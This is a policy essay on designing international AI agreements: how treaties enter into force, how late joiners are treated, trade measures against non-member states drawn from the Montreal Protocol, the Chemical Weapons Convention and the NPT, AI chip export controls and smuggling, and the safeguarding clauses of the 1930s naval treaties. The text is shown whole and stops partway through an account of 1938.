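The convention demands little from a state with advanced AI laboratories. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use. A company could therefore train an extremely capable model without coming under the convention, if its testing did not affect anyone's rights. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector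 activity to limit what the treaty achieves. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the convention's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. Looser terms may well have made it easier for non-European governments to sign.

They have not produced many ratifications. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio that draws on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests some reasons. Ratification can require legal reviews and new national rules as well as a vote in parliament. Once the convention is in force, its parties will start to meet, interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. A government that has only signed avoids most of this and already gets credit for supporting the convention.

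### How many states does a treaty need before it starts?

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and their ratifications would be enough together with the EU's. If the last of these ratifications came on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, and the Committee of Ministers could then consider inviting China to join. None of the four states has a frontier AI company, so this rule has the same weakness as Miotti and Wasil's.

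| Treaty | What it needs to start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's compute cap | Any two ratifications | Only a draft |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five ratifications, three of them by members | One ratification in two years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force in 1970, 20 months after opening |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | All 44 states named in an annex | Not in force after 30 years |

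The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. These states took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. By 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 were not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

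Like any minimum participation clause, the list spares states the risk of going first. But it also lets each of the 44 states block the treaty from taking effect, even if that state never wanted a treaty. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the Geneva negotiations, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. Since 1999, the states that have ratified have held conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot vote to bring the treaty into force without the holdouts.

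The treaty has still had some effect. A preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea announced any. Separate national moratoriums explain some of this restraint. But no state can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it is in force, and the same delay would do more harm to an AI agreement that depended on inspections. States that were ready could avoid some of the delay by applying the agreement provisionally among themselves, which the Vienna Convention allows.

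The NPT's rule seems a better model. It required ratification by the three governments that had led the project and already wanted the treaty, plus any 40 other states. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons by then, could not delay it by staying out. An AI treaty on this pattern might require ratification by the United States, China and any ten other states. Naming every country that might one day build frontier AI would repeat the mistake of the test ban. The list would also soon be out of date, because a frontier data centre can be built in months, whereas the reactors on which the test ban based its list take years to build and are easy to count.

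### Who should found an AI agreement?

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Larger training runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement is viable without both countries, that most others will follow them, and that rules are quicker to change when few states have to consent. The council could later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

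The draft's closing articles cover revision, review and withdrawal but contain no procedure for joining. An appendix describes a hypothetical path, not a recommended one, by which membership might grow. In it, the two powers start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on important systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries can copy the report format and begin disclosing voluntarily. Next, the two powers lead negotiations on the actual limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement takes effect only after these steps. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early part of this sequence.

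The weakness is that nothing happens unless both governments want it. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), by researchers linked to the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, explains why other countries might not want to wait. If the superpowers race, a middle power can only hope that one of them wins without starting a major war or losing control of its AI, and that the winner then respects other countries' sovereignty. In a companion proposal, middle powers form a coalition first, then use economic pressure to bring in the superpowers. This pressure increases as the coalition grows.

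There is some political support for starting without the superpowers. Members of the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution whose demands include an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The Finnish and Norwegian statement of September 2026 also came from smaller powers, though it asks for much less. A coalition like this can agree on a text quickly because its members have few frontier developers to restrain, but for the same reason the text achieves little by itself. The coalition's influence over the superpowers would depend on its members. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together could withhold chipmaking machines, memory and manufacturing that American companies need, whereas Finland, Norway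 and Canada could not.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies form a club. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them. The allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could offer access to chips to states that join and withhold it from those that do not. They also trust each other more than the United States and China do, which should make inspections easier to agree. But China, the most important outsider, might see the club as an attempt to contain it and invest even more in its own chips, which would give it less reason to join later. The plan also needs an American government that wants international rules, and Trump rejected them in September 2026.

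States that join later have to accept rules they did not write. The MIRI draft is the most extreme case, because the rules could keep changing without their consent. Its council, which might have only two members, could amend the agreement by consensus, while the other parties could only make recommendations. However, only council members would have to fund the regular budget. Under the Council of Europe convention, by contrast, a late joiner from outside Europe has to contribute money, but no amendment takes effect until every party has accepted it. Such a state still has less say than a European one, because the Committee of Ministers, where it has no seat, must approve the amendment first.

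A state's influence over the rules depends partly on whether it helps make them. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on governing AI. It is less clear how much helping to draft an agreement affects a state's decision to join it. Six of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its AI convention have not signed it. However, France and China both joined a nuclear treaty that they did not help write.

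### Late joiners to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Neither France nor communist China took part in the NPT negotiations of the 1960s, France because it chose not to take its seat and China because it didn't have one. France announced in 1968 that it would not sign the treaty but would behave as if it had. China denounced the treaty for years as a way to protect the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and both countries joined in 1992.

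France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 on good terms. The treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and both had done so. They could therefore keep their arsenals and have the same privileges as the United States. It is hard to tell how much this influenced them, because the same terms had been available since 1968. By 1992 the Cold War had ended, and inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which made the spread of nuclear weapons look like a more urgent problem. At the least, because the treaty had no deadline for joining, both countries could join when their politics changed, without a new negotiation.

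South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It had secretly built six bombs and taken them apart before joining, but it did not admit this until March 1993. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that it was hiding any. A similar check would be much harder for AI. Inspectors can use a plant's records to work out how much enriched uranium it could have produced, and each kilogram can be in only one place, but a government that claimed to have deleted a prohibited model could have kept a copy on a few hard drives.

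Negotiators also have to decide what late joiners may keep. The NPT's cut-off date for recognised nuclear-weapon states did not move when India tested a device in 1974, so India could join only by giving up its weapons. It has stayed out, and nuclear suppliers later exempted it from some of their export rules. A later cut-off might have brought India in, but it would also have shown other countries that they could build a bomb first and join afterwards.

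The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP from 2028, and a state outside it trains a model with ten times that much computation in 2030, then applies to join in 2031. If the state can keep the model, other governments learn that they can gain by waiting. If it has to destroy the model, it may prefer to stay out, and nobody could be sure that it had destroyed every copy. The MIRI draft lets members continue training models that already existed when the agreement entered into force, up to a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Its definitions have no separate category for a model that an outsider built after that date but before joining. A compromise might be to let the late joiner keep the model on monitored premises but ban further training. This would reward delay less than full ownership would, and the other members could at least see how the state was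 using the model.

### Following a treaty without being a member

Some governments cannot join because other states do not recognise them. This matters for AI because of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying what Taiwan does about nuclear weapons. Taiwan declares that it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

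The paper says Taiwan never signed the NPT, which is not quite right. The government in Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970, when it still represented China at the United Nations. Most countries now recognise Beijing instead and do not treat Taiwan as a party, but the inspections have continued under a 1971 agreement. A public declaration can also have legal weight. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere solely through public statements by its president and ministers.

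Taiwan's good record is due in large part to American pressure. The United States made it stop suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for its security and reactor fuel.

An AI version of Taiwan's nuclear arrangement would be more awkward than the MIRI paper suggests. Article I of its draft allows only parties to own or operate chip factories that could, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. Taiwan would not be a party, so on a literal reading it would have to give up the factories that the arrangement is meant to supervise. The drafters could write an exception, but inspections would still be a problem. In the nuclear arrangement, Taiwan deals with the IAEA and a friendly power. Under MIRI's rules, a large training run in Taiwan would need the approval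 of Chinese inspectors on site, which Taipei would probably see as a threat to its security. A separate agreement could provide for inspectors from other countries, but if the technical body had to approve it, China could veto it.

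## What can members do about states that remain outside?

A treaty's members cannot give orders to a state that stays out, but they can decide what to sell to it and buy from it. Some older treaties set rules for this trade. The Montreal Protocol closes members' markets to outsiders, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts what outsiders may buy, and the NPT lets outsiders buy if they accept inspections. Designs for AI agreements draw on all of these, but they rely far more on members' control of a single product, the AI chip.

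### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Any country with a modest chemical industry could make CFCs, so limits on the existing producers might have moved production elsewhere. The negotiators therefore restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The original *Article 4*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gave each party a year from the protocol's entry into force to stop importing the chemicals from these non-parties. The export rule was weaker, because it barred only developing countries that had joined from selling to non-parties, starting in 1993. Richer parties could still sell to them, but another article made them count those sales against their own allowance.

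The parties later tightened the rules, and UNEP's *Article 4* as amended bans every party from exporting to non-parties and covers newer groups of chemicals. Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and may not subsidise such exports. Both versions exempt technology that helps contain, recycle, destroy or replace the chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip exports to outsiders but keep sharing methods for testing models with them, since members gain if an outsider's laboratories have fewer accidents.

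A ban on the raw chemicals alone would have let outsiders sell them inside finished goods. Parties to the protocol were therefore to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing those too. They were also to find out whether they could ban goods made *with* CFCs but no longer containing any. Electronics firms used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and a customs officer cannot tell which solvent was used on a clean board. In 1993 the parties decided that this last ban was not feasible. An AI agreement would immediately face the same difficulty, because nobody can reliably tell whether an outsider's model was used to help write a piece of software.

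Parties to the Montreal Protocol may trade with a state outside it, despite the trade bans, if the state has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and a meeting of the parties finds that it does. The 1987 text exempted only imports from such a state, while the amended text also exempts exports to it. The parties applied the exemption to Colombia in 1992, in the same group of rulings as UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, and Colombia joined the protocol the next year. A similar clause in an AI agreement would suit a government that accepts the limits but cannot get its parliament to approve the treaty. If the clause covered territories as well as states, it could also apply to Taiwan.

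Developing countries got easier terms. The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 5* let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed under that limit. The limit was generous enough that China, with about 1.1 billion people at the time, could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of world use in 1986. The amended *Article 5* keeps the ten-year delay.

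China and India stayed out anyway. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade ban and the ten-year delay had both been in the treaty since 1987, so the money was probably the deciding factor. But the ban on products was also about to start and would have hurt both countries' exporters.

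### How much did the trade ban achieve?

Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew quickly. Forty-six countries signed it, though *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group, counts them as the first to ratify. About 30 parties, including most of the large producers, had ratified the protocol when it took effect in January 1989. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 163 ratifications by 1997, and membership became universal in 2009. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now lists 198 parties.

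It is hard to tell how far the ban persuaded states to join, because substitutes for CFCs became cheaper in the same years and evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew. South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of trade. It exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, and would have lost customers in member states if it had stayed out. But members hardly ever had to enforce the ban against a large outsider, so there is little evidence to show whether the threat worked or was unnecessary.

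Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, looks for evidence in the dates on which countries ratified. In his model, every government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. If free riding dominates, each new member makes the remaining governments less eager to join, and ratifications spread out. If each new member makes staying outside less attractive, as a trade ban should by shrinking the market left to outsiders, each ratification speeds up the others. Wagner estimates the direction and strength of this effect, then changes parts of the model to see which mechanisms could produce it. He needs the model because ratifications can also cluster when governments react to the same scientific news at the same time.

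Later amendments to the protocol added new chemicals. A state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as an outsider for trade in it, even if it joined the protocol long ago. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was correlated with faster ratification of these amendments. Liberalisation may not have caused the faster ratification, since governments that favour trade agreements may also favour environmental ones.

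### Chemicals that outsiders may and may not buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for sales to non-parties. It does not ban all trade because many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses, and a complete ban would have hurt factories that make ink and plastics.

| Schedule | Example | Sales to non-parties |
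|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | Allowed with a certificate until April 2000, banned since then |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas and a raw material for plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

In the certificate, the buyer's government states the final users, the quantities and the purpose, and promises that nobody will resell the chemical or use it in weapons.

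The three-year wait for Schedule 2 gave outsiders time to join before the ban affected them. It may have helped persuade the United States to join. As the Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Other arguments also influenced the decision, but the industry that the treaty would regulate was lobbying for ratification. A ban on AI services from outside an agreement could similarly lead American AI companies to lobby for membership if enough of their foreign customers were in member states.

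The Chemical Weapons Convention started with 87 parties and now has 193. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea probably has a large chemical arsenal, so neither is likely to join just to buy restricted chemicals. Syria also stayed out until 2013, when it joined under the threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The restrictions on trade with non-members therefore seem to have worked on governments that had something to sell and little desire for chemical weapons, a description that may not fit the outsiders that would matter most to an AI agreement.

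### Nuclear supply in return for inspections

Article III of the NPT forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to any state the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state unless inspectors can follow the material. For two decades, many suppliers required inspections only of the items they sold. An outsider could buy a reactor, let inspectors into that building and run an uninspected weapons programme elsewhere with its own equipment. Parties without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, so the inspection rules were looser for outsiders than for these members.

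India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export rules. They did not agree until 1992 that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. Members of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by selling an outsider 5,000 chips on condition that inspectors monitor those chips, without inspecting its other data centres.

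In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the group exempted India from the 1992 rule. India had not joined the NPT and kept its nuclear weapons. It promised to continue its moratorium on testing, tighten its export controls and separate its civilian reactors from its military ones. It then put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. In return it could buy reactors and fuel on the world market, and it has since imported uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others.

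Supporters of the exemption could point out that inspectors gained access to reactors they had never seen. Critics replied that India was short of uranium, and that importing fuel for its civilian reactors freed its own uranium for bombs. They also asked why other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get something India now had while keeping its own. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an earlier contract put them outside the group's rules. But the NPT did not unravel, and no state has left it since 2008.

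The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members is much stricter than the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India. Colombia had to comply fully with the ozone limits before members could trade with it, whereas India met only some of the NPT's requirements. The group decided by consensus, so any one government could have blocked India's exemption, and several tried to before giving in to pressure from the United States. An AI agreement might face similar pressure to exempt a large, friendly state that wants to buy chips while keeping a military AI programme closed to inspectors.

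### Proposals and rules for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes the closest AI counterpart to these treaties. An international organisation would certify *jurisdictions*, meaning states as regulators, and leave each state to regulate companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether a country's regulators enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.

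Civil aviation already works a little like this. A United Nations agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and other states can keep out airlines from countries with poor supervision. For AI, this approach would need far fewer international inspectors than checking every laboratory, and it would put pressure on the government, which is the only body that can license or shut down a developer. The import rule is weaker because "goods whose supply chains include AI" could soon mean most goods. Customs officers would have to guess whether a product was covered, as they had to guess which solvent had cleaned a circuit board. A rule about AI services that foreign companies sell directly would be easier to apply.

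MIRI's governance team proposes an import ban of this narrower kind, to stop companies in non-member states from undercutting members' firms. The ban would do little about models that anyone can download, since people can get them without buying them or bringing them through customs.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty concentrates on supply. It would reserve chip factories for parties and let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties would control exports of chips and manufacturing equipment, and commit to assist, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states. What those measures might include beyond trade, up to sabotage, is a separate question. The draft has no equivalent of Montreal's exemption, so a non-party that obeyed every limit would still lose access to the chips.

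The draft would also require members to make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. The team also wants to pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them. As incentives to join, member states could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have a share of their costs paid. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's fund, but offers computing as well as money.

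Unlike CFCs or uranium, computing power can be supplied to outsiders without shipping anything to them. A member has little control over a chip once it has sent it abroad, but if it rents out the chip over the internet instead, it can cut off the customer the same day and see some of what the customer is doing. Renting to outsiders on these terms might be safer than refusing them altogether, if members can verify how the customers use the chips.

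The United States has already tried unilaterally to sort countries into groups for chip exports. The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. The other 120 or so countries would each face a limit equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100 chips over three years. A government in this group could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and technology, and approved data-centre companies could exceed the limit.

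The rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Those countries included India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Poland was particularly annoyed, because several other EU members were in the top group and goods are supposed to move freely within the EU. A country could improve its position by negotiating with Washington, but no published standard of AI safety would have moved it into the top group. Trager's plan would at least have avoided that complaint, because any state that met the standards could earn a certificate.

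### Do the members control the chips?

Denying chips to outsiders only works if the members make nearly all of them. MIRI describes the chip supply chain as very narrow, and a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies would control practically all of it. China's chip industry matters most if China is the outsider or decides to supply other outsiders.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's position in 2025 |
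|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US companies | Huawei and others sell usable but weaker chips |
| Manufacture | TSMC, in Taiwan | SMIC makes advanced chips with older machines, at higher cost |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | A prototype that had not produced working chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT was preparing to produce an older generation |

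The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, use extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025, according to an American official who testified to Congress that June.

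MIRI's team calls China's progress slow, which was a fair summary in 2025. But even the later of those two dates is only a few years away, and the halt the team wants could last for decades. A coalition without China could probably deny it the best chips for part of that time, but could not count on keeping chips from China's customers for much longer.

Outsiders would also keep the chips they already have. The MIRI team expects this stock to shrink as chips break down and go out of date, but better algorithms could make up for the loss. If an outsider lost a third of its chips every year but kept up with the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, its remaining chips could still do twice as much as its full stock had done the year before. It is uncertain whether an outsider could keep up, and the team thinks that a state with little computing power would need many years of research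 to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their trade. Much of it goes through companies in third countries that order servers, supposedly for their own use, and then resell them, which end-use certificates are supposed to prevent. Alleged smuggling of top-end chips into China came under scrutiny again just before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

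How much chip smuggling a treaty could tolerate depends on its limit on training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets that limit at 10^24 FLOP and lets anyone keep up to 16 chips unsupervised. They rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If a long training run achieved half of that, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the limit, and a thousand would take a little over three weeks. An outsider could therefore break the limit with less than 1% of the chips that may have reached China illegally in 2024.

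By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP, closer in size to those behind the largest models of 2025, would take 100,000 chips about three weeks. Hiding that many chips in one place is much harder, so chip controls are better at stopping an outsider from racing ahead than at holding it to a low limit. The American rule of 2025 was meant only to stop others from racing ahead. It would have let a buyer in the middle group import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to reach MIRI's limit in two weeks.

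If China joined, the agreement would cover the largest known market for smuggled chips, and the Chinese government could police it. This is one reason the MIRI plan depends so much on Chinese membership. In the same Straits Times report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Trade law, coercion and rival supply chains

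WTO rules generally forbid bans on imports and exports and require each WTO member to treat the others alike. Similar rules apply to many services, probably including AI that companies sell online. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect human life and for essential security interests. When diplomats were negotiating the Montreal Protocol, a legal adviser from the WTO's predecessor thought the exceptions could cover the protocol's trade ban, and no state has ever brought a case against the ban.

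A later dispute suggests what the WTO's judges look for. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing nets drowned sea turtles. The judges first ruled against how it applied the ban, then accepted it in 2001, after the United States had tried seriously to negotiate and had allowed other countries to protect turtles by their own methods. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that exempted outsiders who comply would be easier to defend, because the ban would depend on what a state does rather than whether it has joined.

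Trade law may not restrain anyone much in practice. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for the WTO to judge. The WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. Members of an AI agreement could therefore restrict trade without much fear of a binding ruling against them, but outsiders could retaliate just as freely.

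The objection about coercion is more serious. Suppose Kenya has no frontier developers, and its hospitals and universities want ordinary AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries that have done most to create the danger would decide whether Kenya may have them. The usual reply is that the limit deprives such a country of almost nothing, while shared computing would give it more than it could afford alone. This reply is reasonable as long as the benefits arrive. China and India did not accept the Montreal Protocol until others had offered to pay.

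The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. Members could accept that delay because a few thousand extra tonnes of CFCs did only a little extra harm. If one badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe, a ten-year exemption from the training limit makes no sense. Drafters could instead delay duties that are expensive for poor countries but less urgent, such as contributing to the budget or registering small computer clusters.

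Restrictions also give outsiders a reason to make the restricted product themselves. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with the country, so Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian-designed reactor without help and went on to build more of the same type. The programme was slow and short of fuel for decades, but it still supported a second round of weapons tests in 1998. China has reacted similarly to chip controls, and in 2024 its government set up a new chip investment fund of about $47 billion.

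Defenders of the controls answer that China would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway, since it started its first such fund in 2014, before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. They may be right, but the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

A reliable offer to rent or sell chips on known conditions would weaken this incentive, but recent American policy has not looked reliable. The US government published the three-group rule in January 2025 and withdrew it in May. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a stronger version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers, and in November 2026 his Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China again. After seeing these changes, a government might well decide to pay for its own chip factory, whatever the terms of an agreement.

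## What may members do if an outsider builds what they have given up?

Trade restrictions can fail, and an outsider may then build what the members have given up. Ordinary treaty law does not release the members if this happens. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend a treaty if another party seriously breaches it, but an outsider is not a party and so cannot breach it. A member could argue instead that circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the argument covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI treaty now will have foreseen that an outsider might overtake them.

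Drafters can prepare for this by including a *safeguarding clause*, which lets parties depart from a limit, or act together, when an outsider's conduct endangers them. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s contain several. In 1938 three governments used one in response to an outsider, and their telegrams record how they did it.

### The naval limits of 1922 and 1930

The first of these treaties, usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, limited *capital ships*, which at the time meant battleships and battlecruisers (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The United States and the British Empire could eventually have 525,000 tons of them each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

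The five powers also stopped outsiders from using their shipyards to get round the limits. A warship built in a member's yard for a non-member had to meet the same limits on size and guns. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for data centres, or a foreign customer could rent a member's chips for a training run forbidden to the member's own companies.

The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers and smaller ships, so the powers competed in those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. Britain in particular worried about what France and Italy, which stayed out of that part, might build. Article 21, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, addressed this worry by letting a party raise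 its own totals if it judged that new building by an outsider materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, and they could then add to the same categories in proportion.

Suppose Britain had responded to new French destroyers by adding 15,000 tons to its destroyer limit of 150,000. The United States could also have added 15,000 tons, and Japan, whose limit was 105,500, could have added 10,550, although neither had much to fear from French destroyers. Proportionate increases keep the balance among the members, but they can also lead members outside a local rivalry to build more. American officials disagreed about whether the United States could respond to an increase in light cruisers with heavy ones, and they never settled the question.

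Britain used Article 21 once, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. It did so in 1936, months before the treaty expired. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom* (1936) covers the episode and deals with extra tonnage for all three countries.

Japan had resented its smaller share since 1922. It gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the Washington treaty, according to a list of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial catalogued by Cultural Japan. Under the treaty's rules, this notice ended it for all five parties at the end of 1936. At a new conference in London, Japan then asked for equality with Britain and the United States, did not get it, and walked out on 15 January 1936.

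### The clauses of 1936

The United States, France, and Britain with several of its dominions signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis, who had led the American delegation, called the lack of Japanese and Italian signatures and of any cut in total tonnage regrettable but unavoidable. With Japan outside, the members would not limit how many ships they built, only the size and guns of each ship. They also promised to tell each other about new ships at least four months before starting work on them.

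The treaty had five provisions that released members from some of their commitments. The table is based on the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

| Article | What sets it off | What a party may do | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power fails to accept a 14-inch limit on guns by April 1937 | Use 16-inch guns | None |
| 6 | In a party's opinion, another country's cruiser building materially affects its security | Build larger cruisers, up to 10,000 tons | Only the usual four months' notice of a new ship |
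| 24 | A party goes to war | Suspend any or all obligations | None for the party at war |
| 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine over the limits | Exceed the limits until the treaty expires | Three months |
| 26 | Some other change of circumstances affects a party's security | Change its building programme for that year | Three months |

Article 4 took effect first. Japan refused the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, so the maximum became 16 inches before the treaty came into force that July. The United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the five battleships it was building, because a redesign would have delayed them by about 18 months. Permission to build better ships may not help a member that needs them soon.

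Article 25 was the main safeguard against outsiders. It applied only when an outsider had a ship that broke the limits or had authorised one. Each party then judged for itself how to respond, but a party that wanted to exceed a limit had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to go and why. All of them then had to consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, every party could depart from the limits, including those that had not asked to, unless they had agreed otherwise. They still had to send each other the details of a new ship before laying its keel.

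Article 29 declares that none of the treaty's provisions is a precedent for any future treaty. Later drafters can learn from them anyway.

### How members used the clause in 1938

Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in secret in November 1937. Other governments heard reports of Japanese ships over 35,000 tons but could not confirm them. On 5 February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan for its plans and warned that they would have to treat the reports as true unless Japan explicitly denied them. Japan refused a week later, arguing that exchanging such information was pointless without a limit on total numbers.

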